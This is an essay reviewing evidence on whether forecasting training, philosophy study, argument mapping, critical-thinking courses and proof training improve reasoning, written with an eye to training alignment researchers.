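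A 10% improvement in a Brier score, such as from 0.42 to 0.38, is small in any one forecast. If a forecaster gives the same probability to every event that later happens, a score of 0.42 means that probability is about 54%, and a score of 0.38 means it is about 56%. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, makes the improvement look larger by assuming a perfectly calibrated forecaster. On that assumption, a forecaster who scores 0.42 is 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while one who scores 0.38 is between 74% and 75% confident and right equally often. The training therefore improved a forecast by about two percentage points on the first method, or added four or five right answers in a hundred on the second.

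Most forecasters' average scores were close together, so the gain from training looks larger when compared with the differences between people, at about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations depending on the year. The bias-training games had larger effects, but on tests that closely matched what they taught. In the tournaments, the effect lasted for months, on questions that nobody had rehearsed.

Mellers and colleagues also found that training improved discrimination as well as calibration, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had mostly learned to lower their confidence.

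Experience alone did surprisingly little to improve forecasts. In the second year, untrained veterans scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year they did slightly worse than newcomers (0.36 against 0.33), even though they had seen their scores on dozens of questions by then. A score that arrives three months after the forecast may come too late for forecasters to learn much from it, and it doesn't show which step in their reasoning went wrong.

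People who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. Chang and colleagues call this "targeted practice", but it may be closer to diligence. Scores are averaged over days, so someone who revises a forecast when the news changes will score better without having learned anything about forecasting.

People with higher cognitive ability were also more accurate in all four years. The researchers measured ability with tests of numeracy, abstract reasoning and the habit of checking first answers. Training, updating and ability made largely separate contributions to accuracy. People with higher ability didn't gain more from the course than others, and in the first year they gained slightly less. Together with measures of persistence and open-mindedness, these factors explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

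### Teams and superforecasters

Working with other people helped more than the course did. Mellers and colleagues report average second-year scores for questions that stayed open at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts.

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
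| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%, while working in a team lowered the scores of untrained people by about 18%. Other accounts put the team advantage at about 10% (Medical Xpress, 2015) or 23% (quoted by Kokotajlo), so its exact size is uncertain. Team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate.

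But it isn't clear how much the team members learned. Someone who reads a teammate's good argument and copies the forecast gets a better score, and might do no better alone the next day. Teams also had extra instruction in explaining forecasts and criticising them constructively, so comparing them with people who worked alone doesn't isolate the effect of working in a team. Whether individuals improved hardly matters to a research group that wants better judgments, though it matters a lot to a training programme whose graduates will disperse.

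The superforecasters' scores were about a third lower than those of ordinary trained teams in the middle weeks. Some of this gap must be a selection effect, since the researchers had picked these people for their accuracy. The superforecasters didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if the first year's ranking had been mostly luck. Mellers and colleagues think putting the best people together also accelerated their learning. They may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for regular teams.

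### How well the training result holds up

Only 7% of people left the tournament in the first year and 3% in the second. The 30-question threshold in Chang and colleagues' analysis is more worrying. The nine original groups averaged 177 people. If the three groups working alone started at about that size, the threshold removed about a third of the trained forecasters but only about a seventh of the untrained ones, so the trained people who remained may have been unusually committed. This can't explain the whole effect of training, though, because Mellers and colleagues also found it when they analysed almost everyone who had started.

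The four years are not independent experiments. Returning forecasters stayed in their old groups, so about three quarters of the trained people in the second year had also taken part in the first. Among newcomers alone, the advantage of training was 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. None of these differences is statistically significant by itself, but all three favor training, and together they would be hard to attribute to chance.

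Training might also have worked by making people feel they ought to try harder, since the untrained groups received no substitute course. The evidence on effort is mixed. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending slightly less time on the tournament than untrained ones (3.7 hours a week compared with 4.1), and they made no more forecasts overall. But they revised their forecasts more often, especially in the third year, when they made 4.27 per question compared with 1.90. In the first two years, training still predicted accuracy after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early and how often people forecast.

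The most serious challenge came a decade later, when *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalysed the first two years with a method that estimates each person's underlying ability from their pattern of answers. The benefits of training and teams shrank, vanished or in some cases reversed once the analysis allowed for differences in how people took part. Forecasters could look better than they were by choosing easier questions and answering late, when the outcome was almost clear. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are part of being a good forecaster. Mellers proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers every question in the same period, which would largely settle the disagreement.

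Until someone runs it, how much the dispute matters depends on what the training is for. An intelligence agency may well want analysts who know which questions they can answer, but alignment researchers need something different, because the questions that matter most to them may be the ones they are least likely to get right. In the first week, trained people working alone were already ahead in both years (0.40 against 0.44, and 0.42 against 0.46), which is some evidence against the idea that lateness explains everything. In the second year, however, the overall benefit of training was statistically clear only in the middle weeks, and trained teams began slightly behind untrained ones.

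Nobody knows which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast. Only comparison classes were associated with better scores. Forecasts with that box ticked averaged 0.17, against 0.37 for those with no boxes ticked (lower is better). The political principles, taken as a group, made no difference. But people chose when to tick a box, and they may have used comparison classes mostly on questions where past cases made the answer fairly obvious. Forecasts with the post-mortem box ticked scored very badly, probably because people write post-mortems after a forecast has failed.

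The first-year results also make it hard to credit any single principle for the benefit of training. Chang and colleagues found scenario training and probability training equally effective, although their content was quite different and scenario training resembled what intelligence analysts already learned. Mellers and colleagues, with a larger sample, found probability training somewhat better. Much of the benefit could still come from something both courses shared, such as a reminder to question a first impression.

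A later analysis, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), reports that more than half the gain from training came from reducing noise, meaning scatter in people's forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome. The same was true of teams and of superforecasters. The researchers had expected training to correct biases, which push forecasts in a consistent direction. If so much of the gain came from reducing noise, the course may have made people steadier more than it made them insightful. Steadiness would be useful in conceptual work too, but it wouldn't help anyone find a missing premise.

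Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project, advertises much larger gains. According to a flyer from Good Judgment (2023), people who took its two-day workshop went from 8% worse than the crowd on its public forecasting site to 9% better. Graduates of a longer course were 33% more accurate than untrained people who had joined the site at the same time. Good Judgment sells this training, and it doesn't mention random assignment in the flyer. People who sign up for several training sessions are likely to be more motivated than people who only open an account, and the longer course included mentoring by superforecasters while the graduates were making the forecasts.

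Most of the evidence for the Good Judgment Project's standard training still comes from the project's own experiments. In an independent study, *Superforecasting reality check* (2020), Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues ran a nine-month tournament with 314 recruits, mostly from academia and the public sector. They randomly assigned people either to the standard training or to the same training plus 20 minutes on structured methods of judgment. They found what they call preliminary evidence that the extra 20 minutes produced more superforecasters. But more than a third of the recruits dropped out, there were only 14 questions, and everyone had some training, so the study can't show whether the standard training works.

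### Superforecasters on AI

The Good Judgment Project's questions were mostly about politics and economics, with answers due within about a year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warned that the project's lessons might not apply to technological progress or to events further in the future. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tested this by asking 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its results can show how well proven forecasting skill carries over to such questions, but it didn't compare trained with untrained people.

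By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
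| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts may have done better because they knew the field better, or because they expected faster progress in whatever they worked on. The climate questions fit the second explanation. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The four AI results also aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would have got all of them wrong.

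Across all 38 questions, superforecasters' skill gave them no visible advantage over people who knew the subject. The two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. As individuals, neither group did better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, but those assumptions are hard to beat when most questions concern rare events or slow trends. On AI, superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate.

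People who forecast short-run questions well were neither more nor less worried about the period to 2100 than people who forecast them badly. A funder therefore can't use the short-run scores to decide which side is right about long-run dangers, although the organisers had also hoped the scores would show whose views to trust. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions, because accurate people could be better at judging them and still disagree.

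Distance in time isn't the only obstacle, and it may not always be the main one. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, discusses later work by Tetlock that undercuts the generalisation that accuracy always falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Some distant political events are evidently predictable. Conceptual questions present a different obstacle, because waiting longer doesn't answer them.

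### Questions that never resolve

Forecasters can sometimes replace a question that resolves too late with one that resolves sooner. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One side put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. A researcher could do the same for a claim about how future systems will behave, but not for a definition of manipulation, because no event before 2030 would show whether the definition captures what people mean by the word.

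Even comparison classes, the most promising part of the course, depend on past cases with known outcomes. Chang and colleagues give the example of the US intelligence agencies' confidence in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Fewer than 4% of countries had nuclear weapons. About 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and in the Middle East about 17% did. An analyst has to decide which figure to start from, but can at least count the countries. To estimate how often arguments similar to a given argument about AI have turned out sound, a researcher must first decide which of the earlier arguments were sound, and philosophers may still be disputing those too.

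Tournament forecasters also start from a question that somebody else has made precise. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues note that analysts still disagreed in 2023 about whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as an end to hostilities. The question writer has to define "peace" before anyone can score a forecast about it. Settling such definitions is often most of the work in conceptual research, and the tournaments didn't score anyone on it.

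## Does studying philosophy make people reason better?

Philosophy students practise many skills that the forecasting tournaments did not score, such as asking what a word like "knowledge" or "harm" should mean, what an argument assumes, and whether an objection applies to the argument it is meant to challenge. If any established subject trains precise conceptual reasoning, philosophy should. Philosophy graduates also do very well on reasoning tests, and many departments advertise the scores to attract students. But people choose what they study, so the scores may be high only because good reasoners are more likely to choose philosophy.

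### Good reasoners choose philosophy

Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed the research and found no strong evidence either way. To check whether philosophy attracts people who already reason well, they also surveyed 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course at the University of North Carolina. The survey included four questions with tempting wrong answers, such as what place you are in after you pass the runner in second place (second, not first). The students got more of these right than any group in existing data on American adults, including people with graduate degrees.

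A week of studying philosophy can't have produced the students' lead on the survey. But nobody gave the survey to first-week students of other subjects, so some of the lead may come from being at a selective university.

Other tests are too easy to be very informative about highly educated people. Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed data on 678 adults and found that those who had studied philosophy did better on simple logic problems at most levels of education. The difference disappeared among people with doctorates, because nearly all of them scored close to the maximum.

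Following the same students over time gives better evidence. Kerem Oktar and colleagues (2023) asked 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students for their views on 12 disputed moral questions, such as whether eating meat is permissible, at the start and end of a semester. The ethics students changed their views more and reported relying less on intuition when answering. Prinzing and Vazquez analysed the general traits in the same data and found no change in open-mindedness about evidence. The ethics students came to value deliberation more, but their stated preference for intuition also went up. The course clearly affected how they thought about the moral questions it covered. It is harder to say whether they reasoned better, since people can also change their minds for bad reasons.

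### A study of more than 600,000 students

A year later, the same two researchers had much better data. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) used surveys collected between 1990 and 2019 from 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities. Students filled them in at the start of their first year and the end of their last, and 4,843 of these students majored in philosophy.

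This study also found selection into philosophy. Each extra standard deviation on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, raised a student's odds of majoring in philosophy by 57%. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted for students' entering scores, in effect comparing philosophy majors with other students who had started college with the same scores.

Three of the five outcomes come from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and the LSAT, an exam for law school applicants that mainly tests logic. The other two outcomes come from questionnaires on which students rate themselves.

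| Outcome at the end of college | Philosophy majors' advantage after adjustment | In standard deviations | Philosophy's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRE Verbal | 33 points (573 against 540) | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT | about 2 points (157 against 155) | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | no significant difference | – | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (self-rating) | – | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
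| Pluralistic Orientation (self-rating) | – | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

The effect sizes for the exams look somewhat larger than they are. A 33-point gap on the GRE Verbal equals 0.48 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 69 points, but in those years it was well over 100. Prinzing and Vazquez were presumably using the narrower spread among students with similar SAT scores. Measured against the full spread of scores, the advantage is closer to 0.3 standard deviations on the GRE Verbal and 0.2 on the LSAT.

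The exam results also come from fewer people than the headline number, because only students who graduated between 1994 and 2004 reported exam scores, and only a small proportion of students sit either exam. The rankings are even less reliable. For example, pharmacy came second on the LSAT, almost certainly because very few pharmacy students took it.

The self-ratings are weak evidence of better reasoning. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* lists items about how often in the past year a student did things like "support your opinions with a logical argument" or ask questions in class. Philosophy teachers demand logical arguments, so their students have more occasions to use them and more reason to say they do. A commenter on Daily Nous' *The Benefits of Studying Philosophy*, a post about an earlier report on some of these data, suspected that the Habits of Mind questionnaire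 mostly measures how much demanding writing a course requires. Philosophy and English majors scored near the top and engineers near the bottom. Another commenter, Justin Fisher, noticed that part of philosophy's advantage arose because philosophy students were less likely than others to stop asking questions in class as they got older.

### What the adjustment can't remove

The 2025 data count against critics' long-held suspicion that philosophy majors' exam scores reflect their backgrounds. *A Case of Class Over Curriculum?* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that privilege and economic class explain the LSAT results better than the curriculum does. In a second analysis, Prinzing and Vazquez weighted students so that philosophy majors and other students were similar in household income, parents' education, sex, race, religion, politics, college and SAT scores. The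 philosophy majors' advantage stayed at about 30 points on the GRE Verbal and 2 on the LSAT.

Philosophy's average could also be too high because of who takes the exams, if only the best philosophy students apply to graduate school while average students in other subjects apply too. Prinzing and Vazquez reply that high SAT scores should then predict taking the exams more strongly among philosophy majors than among other students, and they found no sign of this. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely to take the LSAT, which if anything should make those who took it a less select group. But the SAT comparison covers only what the SAT measures. Someone who has planned on law school since age 18 may prepare harder for the LSAT, and the surveys don't record preparation.

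Students reported all these exam scores themselves. In the comments on Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, Chris Surprenant, who runs large surveys of students, confirms that students exaggerate. Surprenant seems right that this matters only if philosophy students exaggerate more than others, and that there is no reason to think they do.

Adjusting for SAT scores also leaves some of the original difference between students, because the scores are a noisy measure of ability. Suppose philosophy majors start college half a standard deviation ahead in verbal ability, college changes nobody's verbal ability, and the SAT has a reliability of 0.9. The adjustment removes nine tenths of the lead, and the remaining 0.05 standard deviations look like a benefit of studying philosophy. That is too little to explain the result. The remaining difference could be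 larger for abilities that the SAT barely tests, and Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. They suggest giving students the same reasoning test at the start and end of college.

Philosophy may attract students who would have improved faster in any subject. Several commenters raised this possibility, and starting scores can't rule it out. Prinzing replied to a sceptic in the comments on Daily Nous' *Studying Philosophy Makes People Better Thinkers* that the analysis allows for initial differences. It does, but the objection is about how fast students improve afterwards. Comparing philosophy majors with students who began the major and left, or with those who took only a few courses, could be informative.

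The philosopher David Wallace proposed a lottery. Researchers would pay students, perhaps $1,000 each, to apply for an introductory philosophy course until it had at least twice as many applicants as places. They would then draw names to fill the places and test all the applicants at the end of the course. In a more expensive version, they would pay students likely to major in philosophy $50,000 to let a coin toss decide whether they must give up the subject.

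*Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* (Vazquez and Prinzing, 2025), an article for general readers, discloses that the American Philosophical Association funded the study. The association has an interest in the result, and its own journal published the study. Still, the same researchers had reported a year earlier that the evidence was inconclusive. The null result on the GRE Quantitative is also reassuring, because if philosophy majors were simply more able or more diligent than their SAT scores showed, they should have gained an edge in mathematics too. The pattern looks more like that of graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry, who improved at whatever their subject made them practice. So philosophy probably does improve verbal and logical reasoning a little, though English majors also did well on the GRE Verbal, and some of the gain may come from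 reading and writing difficult prose.

Neither exam requires test-takers to say what "agency" should mean, though the LSAT's logic questions do require them to find assumptions and flaws in paragraph-long arguments. A study by Farieta and Delprato (2024) comes closer to measuring precise conceptual reasoning. According to Prinzing and Vazquez, it matched Colombian student teachers who had studied philosophy with others who hadn't, and found that philosophy appeared to improve their scores on reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

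### Argument mapping

Three years of philosophy is a long time to study for a small gain in reasoning, so it matters whether one part of the teaching produces most of that gain. The best candidate is argument mapping, in which students draw an argument as a diagram. The conclusion goes at the top, the premises that support it go underneath, and each objection is attached to the specific claim it challenges.

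Take this exchange. "People shouldn't eat octopuses, because octopuses can feel pain." "But people eat fish, and fish can feel pain too." A student might map it like this:

- Conclusion: people shouldn't eat octopuses.
  - Premise: octopuses can feel pain.
  - Unstated premise: people shouldn't eat animals that can feel pain.
    - Objection: people eat fish, and fish can feel pain.
    - Unstated premise of the objection: eating fish is acceptable.

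The student has to find the unstated premise to draw the map, because the stated premise doesn't imply the conclusion by itself. The map also shows that the objection is to the general rule, not to the claim about octopuses. The objection works only against people who think eating fish is acceptable, so a vegetarian can agree with everything the objector explicitly said and still keep the conclusion.

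Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested a 12-week undergraduate seminar at Princeton built around argument maps. Each week, students analysed excerpts from contemporary philosophy papers, mapped the arguments in software, and got individual feedback. The comparison group was students who were interested in the seminar but couldn't enrol. Both groups took LSAT Logical Reasoning questions before and after.

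Seminar students improved more than the comparison group on LSAT questions, by 0.71 standard deviations. Markers who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored seminar students' final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than essays from a parallel lecture course. Those are big effects for one semester, and the LSAT result is some evidence of transfer, because the seminar taught philosophy texts and not LSAT questions. The study is more convincing than most because the comparison students had also wanted to take the seminar. But Cullen and colleagues didn't assign places at random, and the students who got in may have differed in ways the first test missed.

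The study also doesn't show that the diagrams caused the gain. Students in a small class with marked work every week might have improved as much using ordinary prose. In their 2024 review, Prinzing and Vazquez point out that mapping courses usually have students work in groups, and people reason better in groups anyway. They also warn that researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish.

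The review also describes a 2007 master's thesis by Claudia Álvarez Ortiz, which combined 52 studies and found that philosophy courses in general improved critical thinking no more than other courses did, while argument mapping improved it substantially more. In another study it describes, by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2015), mapping seemed to help students who started out weak, but students who started out strong got worse. The review suggests that mapping may hold strong students back, which would be a problem for anyone training alignment researchers. The result could also be a statistical artefact, because people who score unusually high or low on a noisy first test tend to score closer to the average on the second, whatever happens in between.

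### Courses in critical thinking

Critical-thinking courses teach people to evaluate claims and arguments without the rest of philosophy. Abrami and colleagues (2015) combined hundreds of studies of such teaching, with students from primary school pupils to adults, and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary by education researchers in Munich, breaks down a larger initial set of 852 results by study design. The average effect was 0.39 in studies that only tested students before and after a course, 0.33 in studies with a comparison group, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. The effect shrinks only a little as the designs get stricter, so most of it is probably real.

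The effects vary widely around the average. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) cites an earlier analysis in which Abrami's group reviewed 117 studies and concluded that how teachers teach critical thinking makes a considerable difference. Van Gelder develops argument-mapping software, so he has a stake in that conclusion. The group's 2015 analysis found benefits from discussion, realistic problems and mentoring, all of which a research fellowship could provide.

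Students also improve without a special course. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016), a meta-analysis, puts the gain in critical thinking over a four-year degree at about 0.6 standard deviations across subjects. Some of that gain may just come from growing up, because few of the studies tested people of the same age who weren't at college.

*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) follows 113 students in critical-thinking classes and compares them with 284 in introductory philosophy or ethics classes at the same university. The critical-thinking classes taught five rules, each with a slogan, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." Students first saw each rule in a case that almost everyone gets right, and committed to it. They then spent the rest of the semester on cases where the rules were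 harder to recognise, with cases for different rules mixed together.

In the test, students read some facts and a conclusion and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one item, the facts were that crime in Moldova fell by 3% in the two years after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had reduced crime. Two of the seven arguments were reasonably good, included to catch students who had learned to reject everything.

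| Argument | Trained, before → after | Other philosophy students, before → after | 16 months later, trained / others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infers a cause from a correlation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 3.39 / 4.98 |
| Ignores regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 3.18 / 4.25 |
| Counts money already spent | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 1.86 / 4.17 |
| Ignores better alternatives | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 2.32 / 4.95 |
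| Expects luck to even out | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 1.86 / 2.52 |
| Good argument about a cause | 4.21 → 3.97 | 4.15 → 4.24 | 3.68 / 4.17 |
| Good argument for an action | 6.10 → 5.88 | 6.17 → 6.12 | 5.57 / 6.27 |

The trained students improved greatly on four of the five errors and had little room to improve on the fifth. Students who took a semester of ordinary philosophy did not improve on any of them (third column). Philosophy students evidently don't pick up such rules from reading and debating arguments about other things.

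The lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one. Only 94 of the 397 students answered the follow-up, and 28 of those had been trained. Among the 94, the gaps between trained and untrained students on the four errors were still about 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations, on new questions. But every test had the same format, with one question per rule, and the trained students' own teacher was one of the researchers behind the tests. Florida State University (2026) reports that Bishop had spent several years developing the class. Students also chose their own courses, although the two groups started out almost level. The trained students also became a bit more critical of the good arguments, by about half a standard deviation on one of them after 16 months, and being too quick to dismiss sound arguments is also a fault in a researcher.

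All five rules have agreed right answers, so students could practise them with clear feedback. The commitment method might still suit conceptual work. A teacher could use an obvious case to get students to agree that refuting one of two independent arguments for a claim doesn't refute the claim, and then keep presenting disputes in which people forget this.

Teaching philosophy to children has produced weaker results. In Philosophy for Children, primary school pupils discuss philosophical questions as a class. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015) evaluated the programme with more than 2,000 pupils in England and reported small gains in reading, mathematics and reasoning, but other researchers harshly criticised their statistics. Lord and colleagues (2021) then tried to replicate the findings in a larger and more rigorous trial, which deserves more weight, and found no significant effects. This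 counts against the idea that philosophy makes people cleverer in general. The children may still have learned something about arguing, because the trial measured attainment in school subjects, which a discussion class doesn't directly teach.

In *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) finds compelling evidence that people who are good at justifying claims and answering challenges also write better and learn their subjects in more depth. Ability could easily explain much of that link, since a bright student is likely to be good at both arguing and coursework.

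### Do professional philosophers judge more reliably?

Bishop and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about philosophical training, note evidence that professional philosophers have biases similar to other people's. If years of philosophy steadied people's judgment, professionals should show the clearest benefit. The best-known experiments on these biases are by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman.

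*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) tested whether the order in which people consider moral dilemmas affects their judgments. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone into its path. People who have just considered the push tend to judge the switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. The order shouldn't matter, because the switch case is the same either way. But order affected philosophers about as much as it affected academics in other fields and people outside academia.

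Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The order in which philosophers had seen the dilemmas substantially changed which principles they endorsed. They seem to have adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

A second study, in 2015, added a choice between two responses to a disease, described either by how many people would be saved or by how many would die. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Making people pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't help. Philosophers who reported expertise on these issues, or settled opinions about them, did no better.

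Many philosophers reply that this tests the wrong thing. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch, for example, have argued that philosophers rest their conclusions on arguments, and rely on gut reactions to cases much less than their critics suppose. On this view, a philosopher's expertise lies in seeing what follows from what, and nobody should expect it to produce steadier intuitions. A little direct evidence supports this. Bishop and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students weighed evidence and evaluated arguments better than graduate students in some other fields, though selection could also explain the difference.

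The reply is persuasive about the verdicts on trolleys but less so about the principles, because philosophers use general principles as premises. If the order of two examples can change which premises an expert accepts, an expert who reasons skillfully from those premises will carry the error into the conclusion, and the error may be harder to notice because the reasoning is good.

Alignment researchers can run into the same problem whenever they test a definition against cases. Someone who has just agreed that a thermostat isn't an agent may then reject a definition they would have accepted after thinking about a chess program. A research group could easily check for this by giving half its members the cases in reverse order before anyone discusses the definition.

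## Does training in mathematical proof build rigour that carries over?

Mathematicians have firmer standards than philosophers for what follows from what, so a proof course looks like a good place to learn rigour. People have long believed that this rigour carries over to other subjects. Plato thought that even dull pupils became quicker after training in arithmetic. John Locke wanted people to study mathematics "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures".

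Psychologists call this idea the theory of formal discipline, and many of them gave up on it during the 20th century. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) recounts some of the reasons. In 1924 Edward Thorndike found that a year of arithmetic, geometry or algebra barely improved pupils' intelligence scores. In 1986 Patricia Cheng and colleagues found that 40 hours of training in the logic of "if … then" statements did not significantly improve people's performance on a standard set of logic puzzles.

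### A year of advanced mathematics

Attridge and Inglis tested the theory again with students aged about 16 in five English schools. The students had just chosen the few subjects they would study until 18. Some had chosen mathematics, and the rest English literature without mathematics. Of the 124 students, 82 took the same tests near the start and at the end of the school year.

The main test had 32 questions, of four kinds, about simple "if … then" rules, such as "if a card has a T on it, then it also has a 7". For each question, students read a rule and one further fact, then decided whether a conclusion followed.

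| Further fact | Conclusion | Does it follow? | People who usually accept it | Change among mathematics students (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is a T | There is a 7 | Yes | About 100% | +0.41 |
| There is no T | There is no 7 | No | 55% | −0.61 |
| There is a 7 | There is a T | No | 75% | −0.47 |
| There is no 7 | There is no T | Yes | 60% | −0.45 |

A card without a T could still have a 7, so the two middle conclusions don't follow. The bottom conclusion does follow, because a card with a T must have a 7. After a year, the mathematics students were better at three kinds of question and worse at the bottom one. The literature students' answers didn't change significantly.

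Overall, the mathematics students moved 0.49 standard deviations towards textbook logic, but 0.88 towards what psychologists call a "defective" reading of the rule. People who read it this way treat the rule as irrelevant unless they know there is a T, so they reject every conclusion except the one in the top row.

Attridge and Inglis suggest that the students learned this from the kind of mathematics they were doing. Someone solving an equation assumes it is true and works forward to what follows. Nobody had taught these students logic or proof, and only one of 929 recent exam questions for their course contained an explicit "if … then" sentence. Students usually learn to argue backwards from a false consequence later, when they meet proof by contradiction. But an earlier study by Inglis and Simpson found that mathematics undergraduates' answers did not change over their first year, so a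 university course doesn't necessarily correct the problem.

Conceptual researchers need the inference in the bottom row to refute a definition with a counterexample. For example, if an agent is anything that steers its surroundings towards a target, then a thermostat is an agent. A thermostat isn't an agent, so the definition is wrong. A year of mathematics had not taught the students this general pattern, though they might well have got an example like this right, since people often reason differently about familiar things than about letters and numbers on cards.

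The mathematics students started out better than the literature students at abstract reasoning, though level with them on the card questions. The result held when Attridge and Inglis adjusted for this difference. The mathematics students' scores for abstract reasoning and for checking first answers rose no faster than the literature students', so the year seems to have taught them something specific about "if … then" statements rather than made them cleverer in general. As with philosophy majors, though, the people who chose the subject may have been the ones who would learn most from it. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* can't settle this, because it compares different people, from beginning students to academics, at a single time.

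### Learning to read a proof

Proof is a more promising subject than school algebra, but many undergraduates read proofs badly. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) describes earlier studies in which students rarely spent more than two minutes judging an argument. Some accepted an argument that proved the converse of the intended statement. Hodds and colleagues suspected that such students could reason well enough but weren't reading carefully.

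They taught students a technique called self-explanation. After each line of a proof, students explain to themselves why it is true and why it is there, using earlier lines or things they already know. The training warns them against the easier habits of rewording the line or merely noting that they understand it. The table applies the technique, with invented comments, to the training's practice proof that the positive numbers have no upper limit.

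| Line of the proof | Comment that adds nothing | Self-explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume that the positive numbers are bounded. | "So they have a limit." | "We assume the opposite of the theorem in order to reach something impossible." |
| Then there is a positive number C such that every positive number lies between −C and C. | "OK, I follow that." | "This is what 'bounded' means." |
| C + 1 is positive, so it lies between −C and C. | "C + 1 is in the range." | "C + 1 is positive because C is, and we assumed that every positive number is in the range." |
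| This is a contradiction. | "Right, it's impossible." | "C + 1 is bigger than C, so it can't be in the range. The proof leaves that out." |

In the last line, the reader has to supply a step that the proof doesn't contain, which is very close to finding an argument's unstated premise.

In their first experiment, Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to spend about 20 minutes on the training or about 17 minutes reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then read a new proof, commented on it aloud line by line, and took a comprehension test. Trained students gave about twice as many genuine explanations as the others (11.5 compared with 5.8) and averaged 18.2 out of 28 on the test, compared with 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The markers didn't know who had received the training.

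A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students who read in silence. Training made students look back and forth between lines more often, as professional mathematicians do, but they didn't spend significantly longer on the proof.

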